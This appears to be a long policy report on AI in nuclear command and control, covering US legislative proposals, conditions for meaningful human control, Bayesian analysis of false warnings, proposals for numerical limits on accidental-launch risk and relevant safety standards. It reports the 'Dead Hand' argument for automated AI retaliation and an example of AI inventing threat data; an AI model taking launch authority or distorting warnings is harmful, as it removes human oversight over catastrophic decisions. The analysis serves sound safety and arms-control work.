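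In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A third proposal, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would bar the military from using AI to execute a launch or detonation, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

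If the law only prevents AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, software could still carry out a president's order without any crew. Banning AI only from executing a launch would still allow software to effectively make the decision and pass it to a crew to carry out. A complete rule would need to prevent both and also address the information that reaches the president.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional lethal force. The Pentagon has used that phrase for years without defining it clearly. In an attempt to clarify it, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and return to manual control. The system would also have to give them monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

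None of this is law yet. The House passed its own version of the act by 219 to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to agree to open debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

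### Being present without being in control

Most of these promises use a metaphor from engineering. A person is "in the loop" if the machine has to wait until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the machine continues unless that person stops it. The two arrangements can look identical in normal operation, with the same officer at the same screen. But if the officer collapses or the connection fails, a system with a human in the loop does nothing, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the launch. In terms of the American always/never requirement, having a human on the loop makes it more certain that the weapons will work when ordered, but also makes an unwanted launch more likely.

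Keeping a human in the loop is therefore the safer arrangement for nuclear weapons, but it guarantees very little human control. An officer with only forty seconds, one screen and a "confirm" button still counts as being in the loop. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* observes that people who formally have the last word often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when they are short of time or unsure of their authority to intervene. The labels also fit real systems badly. A drone that circles while it searches for a target may need human approval at one point in a mission and act alone at another, and a program that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out.

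The more ambitious phrases have the same weakness. Campaigners for humanitarian limits on weapons ask for "meaningful human control", and the Pentagon asks for appropriate human judgement. Two governments could commit to the same phrase and run completely different systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* finds that "meaningful human control" lacks measurable criteria for what is meaningful when events move fast, and that appropriate human judgement is often required without any measure of how much is enough.

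Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is a better guide than the metaphor, because he actually controlled what happened at his post. He knew something about first strikes that the satellite system did not take into account, he understood that the system was new and could be wrong, and he was in a position to say so. If he had lacked that knowledge, or had been under orders to pass on every alarm, he would still have been at his post, but the warning would have gone up the chain of command.

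### Conditions that an inspector could test

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The bills introduced in the Senate in June 2026 contain much of what is needed to write such safeguards, though they were drafted mostly with conventional weapons in mind. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* has the most detail on the people who operate a system, and Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* has the most on what the Pentagon must do before it deploys one. Together with the failures described in the previous section, the bills suggest six conditions for human control: time, independent information, the ability to question and reject, training, authority and a record.

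Time is the easiest to measure. The clock should run from when the person first sees the machine's assessment to the last moment when a refusal would still have an effect. A state could set a minimum in advance and time its drills against it. Without a minimum, faster software becomes a reason to expect a faster answer from the person.

Independent information means at least one source that has not passed through the same program. An engineer can test for it by switching the program off and checking what information the officer still has. If the screen goes blank, the officer had no independent source, however many satellites and radars fed the program. The same check would expose a less obvious problem, where two programs from different suppliers make the same mistakes because they learned from the same simulated attacks.

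To question a program's output, a person must be able to see what it is based on. Schiff's bill would require each system to show its operators the quality and sufficiency of its data in real time or close to it, and to separate the human's actions clearly from the machine's. Rejecting the output should also take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation to a superior, the design favors approval.

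Exercises can show whether people use this ability. The organisers would mix false assessments with true ones, without warning, and count how many of each the participants accept. The experiment with West Point cadets did roughly this for aircraft. A nuclear command could limit how many false assessments its officers may accept and how many true ones they may reject. Without the second limit, an officer who rejected everything would pass.

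Training has to cover where the program fails as well as how to run it. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to write down known limitations, failure modes and assumptions before deployment, and training could be based on these. Schiff's bill would have operators and commanders review their training every quarter. For nuclear warning, the leader and anyone who might have to take over from the leader also need training.

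Authority is harder to inspect because it depends on what happens to people who use it. Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable for each use of force, however much AI contributed, so that nobody could blame the software. The officer who assesses a warning also needs the right to report "I do not believe this" without asking permission or damaging their career. Petrov said he was reprimanded afterwards for not keeping his log up to date. An inspector could read the standing orders, but would learn more from the later careers of officers who had overruled a machine in an exercise.

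Petrov's log is also a reminder that people under pressure keep poor records. The system itself should store the data it received, the assessment it produced, the software version it was running, and what each person saw and did. Schiff's bill would require records of data, decision logic and human actions detailed enough for a later review. The Senate committee's draft adds a central collection of failures and near misses. There might be nobody to read such records after a nuclear exchange, but after false alarms and drills, investigators could use them to find out whether the people involved had changed the outcome.

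A command that met all six conditions would have given its people a real chance to exercise control. They could still decide badly.

### A ten-minute warning

Suppose a missile fired from a submarine will land in ten minutes. The timings are invented to show how the conditions work. Satellites detect the launch after one minute. By minute two, an AI program has combined the satellite data with other signals and classified the event as an attack, with "99% confidence". Officers review the assessment and set up a conference, and the leader hears the assessment at minute five. Sending an order and launching takes three minutes, so a leader who wants to fire before the missile lands has to decide by minute seven.

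That leaves two minutes, enough for a short briefing and perhaps one question. A state could set its minimum at two minutes and pass its own test, but it would then have to argue that two minutes is long enough to decide on a nuclear war.

The figure of 99% is also easy to misread. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a tense day is one in a thousand, and the program catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. Over 100,000 such days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the program would report 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 days without an attack. Only 99 of its 1,098 reports, or about 9%, would be of real attacks.

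Now suppose a radar with the same accuracy and entirely separate equipment also reports an attack. The chance that the attack is real rises to about 91%. But if the radar's signal reaches the officers through the same program, and the program repeats its mistake, the chance stays at 9% even though the leader hears that two sensors agree. The second report is useful only if it is independent of the first, and the leader cannot judge that in two minutes. Engineers would have to have determined it years earlier, and someone on the call would have to know what they found.

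The officers would have to question the program between minutes two and five. They could ask which sensors contributed, whether the input resembled anything in the training data and what the raw satellite image showed. If the display showed only a single score, they could do little but pass it on. Authority would also matter most at this stage. The leader can always refuse, but an officer who doubts the assessment must be free to say so before the conference accepts it as established.

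If the procedure provided only a score and two minutes, it would fail the requirements for time and the ability to question, and probably the one for independent information. It would still be consistent with India's promise and comply with section 1638, since a human would decide and humans would turn the keys. It might also satisfy the 2022 formula, because officers would help inform the decision.

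Better software would improve the display but could give the leader only a minute or two more. A leader can gain far more time by declining to launch before the missile lands and relying on the submarines to retaliate. A framework could therefore require the leader to treat any warning that has not met the conditions as unconfirmed, and forbid launching on it. This would be a real restriction for a state that plans to launch on warning, and that state may well refuse it. A state that refused would find it hard to claim that its leader has more than nominal control in the fastest scenario.

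### Which functions to allow, and whether AI should advise at all

The proposals differ most on the middle of the chain. The table shows where the main ones would set limits. A dash means that none of them explicitly takes that position.

| Function of the AI | Would allow | Would restrict | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling warheads, making planning more efficient | US law of 2025 | – | – |
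| Early warning | US law of 2025, with "particular care" | 2022 formula: human involvement where the action is critical | – |
| Advising a leader on launch | – | 2022 formula, as above | *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, or else tight technical limits |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Senate committee's 2026 draft contains no ban | – | Gillibrand's bill, as the Arms Control Association reports |
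| Deciding to launch | Lowther and McGiffin, for retaliation | – | Senate committee's 2026 draft |
| Checking that an order is genuine | – | US law of 2025: AI should not compromise the check | – |
| Carrying out the launch | – | US law of 2025: positive human action | Slotkin's bill |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, by researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, takes the strictest position. They would ban AI from making launch decisions even under human oversight, so a supervisor's veto would not make such a system acceptable. They would also have AI advice on nuclear strategy "banned outright or tightly constrained with technical specificity". Their reasons are the stakes, the speed of execution, and AI's unpredictability, opacity and tendency to drift, meaning that its performance changes unnoticed after deployment.

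The experiments with language models support a ban on AI advice, since the same model often gave different answers to the same nuclear question. The ten-minute warning is another reason for a ban, because advice is most persuasive when the person receiving it has no time to form a view, and a mistake would do the most harm then. A leader would also lose little under a ban, since human advisers would still be available.

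It is hard to say where advice begins. A radar program that filters out a flock of birds already determines what the officer will not see. Later steps label an object as a missile and estimate where it will land. If the program then reports "attack, 99% confidence" to a leader whose plans call for launching under attack, it has in effect recommended a launch. Someone could evade the ban by deleting the "recommended response" line and leaving everything else on the screen. A strict ban might also push AI out of the tested nuclear systems and into ordinary intelligence reports, where it would influence the same leader with fewer checks.

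This reply shows that a ban cannot depend on the word "advice", but a rule could still distinguish between kinds of output. Some outputs describe physical things, such as the number, position, speed and probable type of objects, and officers can compare them with raw data from another sensor. Others concern what an enemy intends or what the leader ought to do, which no sensor can confirm. The rule could allow the descriptions and forbid judgements of intent and rankings of options. An inspector could check compliance by reading the software's specification and looking at its screens.

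Such a rule would exclude a language model that drafts strike options during a crisis. It would also exclude the label "attack", which is partly a claim about intent, but allow a description such as "twelve objects on ballistic paths towards these places". The leader would still feel pressure from that description, so the conditions on time and independent information would have to apply to sensing as well. The Harvard and War College researchers leave room for this by offering tight technical limits as an alternative to an outright ban, and the limits look more workable.

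### The case for automated retaliation

A few writers argue that human control can itself be a danger. In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the time to respond to an attack is shrinking. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could reach the United States before its leaders understood what was happening, and could destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. The two concluded that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", so that no attacker could hope to escape retaliation by killing the president.

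The problem is real, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with it. But Perimeter kept a human crew and waited for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a satellite warning. The case for automation is strongest for retaliation after confirmed explosions on home soil, because this carries far less risk of an accidental war than an automatic response to a warning. But a state that can wait for explosions can usually also wait for a surviving human to decide. British submarine captains carry written instructions for that situation. Communications that survive an attack and a clear order of succession would address much of Lowther and McGiffin's worry without giving a program the power to launch.

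Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive use of automation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. All used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

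Every participant first read a version with a vague warning. In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public then read one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In this automated version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

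After the vague warning, 35% of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automation raised the perceived risk further. Participants put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the computer would decide than when Putin would, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Strong opposition to crossing the line also rose, from 10.9% when Putin would decide to 20% when the computer would.

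The wording may have exaggerated these effects, since participants read an explicit statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement in a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found automated threats more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

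The third experiment matters most for policy. In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both kinds of explicit threat in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if the computer did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, though the shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 points. They did not see a significantly greater risk of an accident with the automated threat.

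Oddly, the MPs became more willing to yield to a threat that they did not find more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. That summary describes the first public survey better than it describes the MPs.

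The experiments do not test Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because they examine a threat made to protect an invasion rather than retaliation for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also say that their findings do not mean states should automate. They did find a possible motive for doing so, since a leader who is losing a conventional war might expect to gain something from giving up control. However, the participants were simply told that the automated system was running. A real government would have to convince its opponent of that during a crisis, and the opponent might suspect that somebody in Moscow could still switch the system off.

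## Can a framework set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch?

A nuclear command could meet every condition for human control and still be likely to launch by mistake. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) therefore proposes that states agree on a single maximum probability of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million per year, and that each state choose how to meet it.

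Saltini and Pan borrow the idea of a numerical limit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors. The NRC illustrates it with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet. The regulator sets that requirement and lets the designer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. In the same way, one state could put AI into early warning while another kept using floppy disks, and both would have to stay under the same limit. Saltini and Pan argue that this approach suits a technology that changes faster than rules do and that each state will use differently. They add that a promise to keep a human in the loop gives no assurance that the risk is below any particular level.

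The proposal depends on what counts as an accident. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), separates four events. A warhead can explode because its parts malfunction. Someone without authority can launch a missile. A technical fault or human error can launch one by mistake. A leader can also follow the procedure but order a launch because of a false warning, which Rowan calls a miscalculated launch. AI in warning and decision support mostly affects this last risk, so a limit that left it out would exclude most of AI's effect. Saltini and Pan evidently mean to include it, since their example begins with false threat data, but a treaty would have to say so explicitly.

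### What reactor regulators did with numbers

Early American reactor rules specified which safety features designers had to install, without regard to how likely each accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated those likelihoods using probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts break a system into parts whose failure rates they can measure or estimate, then combine those rates to estimate the risk for the whole system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded its use of the method after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1986 it adopted safety goals, including that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of being killed in an accident.

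That is hard to calculate, so the agency also uses simpler benchmarks. The NRC's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), a staff proposal to update the goals, says that severe damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000 years. A hundred reactors just meeting the first benchmark would have about one severely damaged core a century.

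This precedent is looser than a treaty limit would be. The NRC staff stress that the figures are goals, not limits, and do not replace ordinary regulations. Saltini and Pan also cite a stricter benchmark from 1986, one large release in a million years. According to a 1998 NRC paper, the policy statement only proposed that figure for further study, and the staff concluded that they could not develop it as framed.

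Reactor regulation has since moved towards the proposal by giving designers more freedom in how they meet safety objectives, but away from its uniform numerical limit. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors. The NRC's *Part 53* page explains that applicants may propose their own design features to meet safety objectives, and that the old single-failure criterion, which concerned the loss of any one component, no longer applies. Applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, and do not have to show continuously that they are meeting them. The regulation requires only that the targets be "acceptable to" the NRC, which in August published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). This works because the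 NRC can refuse a licence. Since nobody has that power over nuclear-armed states, they would have to agree on the number among themselves.

### Limits that already apply to nuclear weapons

The American military has quantified the risk of nuclear weapon accidents since the 1950s. Weaver, an engineer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the early attempts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. One Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s different agencies were using different methods, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime.

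In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, required that the chance of malfunctioning components setting off a nuclear explosion not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire. The second figure assumes that the accident has already happened. Essentially the same criteria apply today.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) also limits the risk of accidental launch. The chance that a missile's engine ignites by accident must be below one in 10 million over the missile's lifetime. For an inadvertent programmed launch, in which the launch sequence runs when nobody intended it, the limit is one in a trillion. Both figures were already in a 1994 Air Force instruction.

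| Event | Maximum probability | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 (goal) | Year of operation | NRC |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 (goal) | Year of operation | NRC |
| Nuclear explosion of a warhead in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | Warhead lifetime | Walske criteria |
| Nuclear explosion of a warhead in an accident | 1 in 1 million | Accident | Walske criteria |
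| Accidental ignition of a missile engine | 1 in 10 million | Missile lifetime | Air Force |
| Inadvertent programmed launch | 1 in 1 trillion | Missile lifetime | Air Force |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 10 million (example) | Year | Saltini and Pan |

Suppose a force of 400 missiles, each with a life of thirty years, just meets the limit of one in a trillion. The chance of such a launch anywhere in the force is then about one in 75 billion per year, which is 7,500 times lower than in Saltini and Pan's example. The Air Force can set such a strict limit because it covers only faults and failures in the weapon system. The entry for authorisation in the same table reads "Not applicable". If a president ordered a strike because of a false warning, every component would have worked as designed, so the launch would not count against the limit.

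### Following a false alarm to a launch

Risk analysts use a diagram called a fault tree to find the ways an accident could happen. It starts with the accident and works backwards to the causes. For example, a launch on a false warning requires a false alarm, a failure to recognise it as false and an order to fire. Because all three have to happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. The false alarm could come from a faulty chip, a training tape or reflected sunlight. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

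An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching at each safeguard, which may work or fail. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI program invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false data become the basis for a strike recommendation. The analyst adds up the risk from every such starting point and compares the total with the limit. If the total is too high, the state has to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

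American analysts already carry out official Inadvertent Launch Analyses, according to Rowan. These use fault trees to combine component failures with human errors, and they cover command and control as well as the missile. There is no public description of the standard the results have to meet.

A short chain shows what the method can reveal. All its inputs are invented. Suppose a warning system produces 10 false alarms a year. The check against a second sensor misses one in 100 of them, and the officers who assess the warning miss one in 100 of the remainder. The leader orders a launch in response to one in 1,000 of the false alarms that get that far. The annual risk is

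10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, ten times Saltini and Pan's example limit.

Now suppose that the state installs AI that halves the number of false alarms. Because the system is rarely wrong, the leader comes to trust it and launches on one in 100 of the false alarms that arrive, instead of one in 1,000. The risk becomes 5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or five in a million. It has risen fivefold even though the software works as its makers promised, and engineers who tested it alone would have reported an improvement.

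Real inputs are hard to choose. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) gives a total of 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or about 144 a year. Using 144 in the chain instead of 10 would probably overstate the risk. It would multiply the result by about 14, but a count that large must include many signals that officers dismissed at a glance, so any given alarm was less likely to get further. Analysts have to define an alarm before counting them, and two states with different definitions could report very different figures for equally safe systems.

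### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if the steps fail independently. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of them, as Weaver recounts, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. An analyst who had multiplied four small probabilities would have thought the bomb extremely safe, but one event defeated three of the safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

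Sandia's engineers later set up a "burned board room" to show visitors how circuit boards and switches behaved after a fire. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and melted boards could create new circuits. The engineers then redesigned the safeguards around simple physical principles. A "strong link" is a switch that passes the arming signal only after it receives a long and unusual pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon cannot explode without, designed to fail in a fire before the barriers around it do. If two such subsystems each fail in one of every 1,000 accidents and their failures are independent, both will fail in one of every million. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

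The warhead figures are credible largely because engineers understand why each part fails safely. Nobody understands a large learned program that well, and AI also tends to connect safeguards that used to be separate. In the invented chain, the officers miss 1% of the false alarms that get past the second sensor. If the cause of the sensor's error also misleads the officers in 10% of those cases, perhaps because both rely on one merged picture, the officers miss 10.9% instead, and the annual risk rises almost elevenfold.

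In the earlier example of a ten-minute warning, the second sensor's report was either fully independent or worthless, but two sensors can also share only some of their errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects every attack and raises one false alarm every 10,000 days. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

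A second sensor with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would confirm only about one of the 10,000 false alarms. Both sensors would then report about 101 alarms, of which 100, or about 99%, would be real. But if 10% of the false alarms had a cause that affects both sensors, the second sensor would confirm about 1,000 of them, and only about 9% of confirmed alarms would be real.

To keep the probability at 90% in this example, engineers would have to show that no more than about one false alarm in 1,000 has a shared cause. They would be looking for a fault that appears once every 10 million days.

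The confidence level a machine reports is no substitute for this work. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system indicated with 99.9% certainty that the United States was under attack, according to *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind*. A radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies Bayes' rule to the warnings before Pearl Harbor. It finds that a model of this kind helps analysts process signals systematically but can never reveal errors in the probabilities they put into it.

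### How much testing would be enough

Engineers cannot prove a very low failure rate just by testing a system and seeing no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure support a limit of one in 100, while a limit of one in a million needs about three million.

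The historical record is far too short to support Saltini and Pan's figure. No state has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945. If each year counts as one trial under unchanged conditions, that record rules out only annual risks above about one in 27. Supporting their figure in the same way would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

Testers can run software through three million simulated alarms quickly, but the result applies only to alarms like the simulated ones. If nobody thinks to simulate a radar echo from the Moon, the test won't show how the software would respond to one. Testers also have to restart the count whenever an update changes how the software behaves.

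Testing each step separately needs far fewer trials. In the invented chain, 300 trials without a failure would support the failure rate of 1 in 100 for each of two steps, and 3,000 would support the rate for the leader's step. But no president would take part in 3,000 drills. Separate tests also cannot reveal whether the steps fail together, which was the problem at Goldsboro.

### What the calculation leaves out

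A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. In 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet, bounced and caused a leak in a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, but the warhead did not detonate. In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Borrie (2014) argues that serious risk is endemic in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to others. He adds that nuclear command has to be complex and tightly coupled for deterrence to work. Extra safeguards do not always help, because they can interact in ways that nobody planned.

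The NRC staff reply to this kind of objection that quantifying risk exposes uncertainty that already exists. They distinguish uncertainty about failure rates, about whether the model is right, and about whether it is complete. The reply is fair, since a state that refuses to calculate its risk faces the same unknown failures. But a calculation cannot reveal failure paths that the model omits, so the NRC still requires several layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. Saltini and Pan would keep that requirement for nuclear command.

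Deliberate attack is a harder problem for the proposal. The reactor goals exclude sabotage because the NRC staff saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". Rowan reports that the US National Academies likewise advised against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at nuclear weapons sites. An intruder who learns which safeguard is weakest will attack that one, perhaps during a crisis, whereas a faulty chip fails at random. Saltini and Pan include cyberattacks among the dangers of AI, yet their reactor precedent does not cover them. A state could instead report how its system performed against a specified set of simulated attacks, although the results would not convert into an annual probability. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this as part of a risk framework that has no numerical limit.

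Analysts also have little evidence for the probabilities they assign to human error. Rowan cites a published analysis that gave a trained Navy operator a one-in-a-million chance of error at one step, with no supporting evidence. Newer methods allow for fatigue, stress and the habits of an organisation, but in 2015 many of them still lacked empirical validation. People have also prevented accidents by breaking the rules, as Petrov did in 1983, and it is hard to say what probability an analyst would have given to that a year earlier. Tests could produce better estimates than guesses, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. West Point cadets accepted 8% of wrong AI answers, though in a low-stakes task, which is far higher than the one in 1,000 used in the invented chain.

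Secrecy makes it difficult for anyone outside a government to judge its figures. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the United States already measures the opposite risk to accidental launch, that a valid order might fail, by estimating the probability that crews will receive the order and carry it out. A military can therefore quantify the performance of nuclear command, but the results are classified, and the institute adds that AI will require new measures. The American organisations that certify the safety of warheads also build, maintain and deploy them, although outside experts review some of the work. Other states would have even less information, and it is unclear whether they could verify a rival's figure without learning its secrets.

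### Estimates of today's risk

Researchers have tried to estimate the present danger from public information. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees and the history of false alarms to estimate the chance that either country would mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a nuclear war. Its 90% range runs from a few hundredths of one percent to about 7% per year. *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (Hellman, 2008) puts the risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis at 0.02% to 0.5% per year. This estimate is not limited to accidents.

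The top of the first range is hundreds of times higher than the bottom, and both estimates depend heavily on the researchers' judgement about events that have never happened. But even a risk of 0.02% per year is 2,000 times Saltini and Pan's example limit. Either the existing systems would fail that limit even without AI, or the estimates are far too high, and outsiders cannot tell which. A government that had agreed to the limit would be under great pressure to choose inputs that made its systems appear to meet it.

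A comparison of the risk with and without AI is easier to defend than an absolute figure. In the invented chain, the risk rose fivefold because the AI halved the false alarms but made the leader ten times more likely to act on one. It would still have risen fivefold if the system had started with 144 alarms a year, or if the second sensor missed one in 20. To judge whether AI makes a given system more dangerous, a state therefore needs good evidence only about the steps that the AI changes, including any new common causes it creates. This fits Saltini and Pan's general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, which looks more workable than a universal number. But that goal accepts the present risk as a baseline, however high it is. States could add fixed limits where tests can support them, for instance on a sensor's false alarms or on how many false assessments officers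 accept in drills.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is unacceptable. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. It would also show which changes matter most. In the invented chain, better software can at best reduce the number of false alarms or catch more of them. A state that refused to launch until it had confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory would cut the last factor to almost zero, whatever software it used.

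## Which existing safety standards could be used, and what do they lack?

Two states could agree on a limit for false alarms and still count different things as alarms. Technical standards are meant to prevent such mismatches. They are published documents that set definitions, requirements or test methods, so that engineers working separately can build compatible equipment and judge it in the same way. Committees of engineers write most standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. Countries take part in ISO and the IEC through their national standards bodies, which comment and vote on drafts until they broadly agree. A major revision can take more than a decade.

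Standards are voluntary unless someone with power over a project makes them compulsory. A defence ministry can write a standard into a contract, and an aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft whose makers did not follow one. A regulator can also put a standard into law, as the NRC did with the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, which covers the safety systems of reactors. Each nuclear-armed state decides for itself which standards its command system must meet. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* finds that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. That is an overstatement for the United States, where the Pentagon has several binding rules, though they have large gaps.

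### Machinery and aircraft

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a device responding correctly, such as a sensor that shuts off an overheating boiler. Engineers list the hazards, decide how far each risk must fall, and assign each protective function one of four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours on average. Engineers can calculate this rate for hardware because they can measure how quickly it wears out. Software errors come from the design, so the standard instead prescribes methods for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing it, which become stricter at each level. The current edition, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels.

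A third edition of the functional safety standard IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers safety equipment for any purpose, so a government could apply the standard to warning systems. But the standard leaves each sector to choose its own integrity levels, and there is no public sign that anyone has chosen them for nuclear command. It also does not cover human factors in detail, although most nuclear false alarms have ended with a person's judgement.

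The third edition of IEC 61508 will cover some AI, using a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Software belongs to Class I if existing safety standards are enough to assure it, to Class II if engineers can close the gaps with additional methods, and to Class III if no known methods would reduce the risk enough. The draft third edition applies to Class II only together with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

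TR 5469 places deep-learning models in Class II or III. A narrow program that distinguishes sunlight from rocket exhaust might qualify for Class II. A language model that advises a leader on an enemy's intentions seems to belong in Class III, because nobody can list the properties that would make such advice safe.

TR 5469 also classifies software by its role. One level covers a program that can make decisions automatically within a safety system, which would include one that suppresses alarms. Other levels cover AI that engineers use only during development, and AI that merely changes how often a safety system has to act. Training has to end before deployment unless the software cannot affect the safety function at all.

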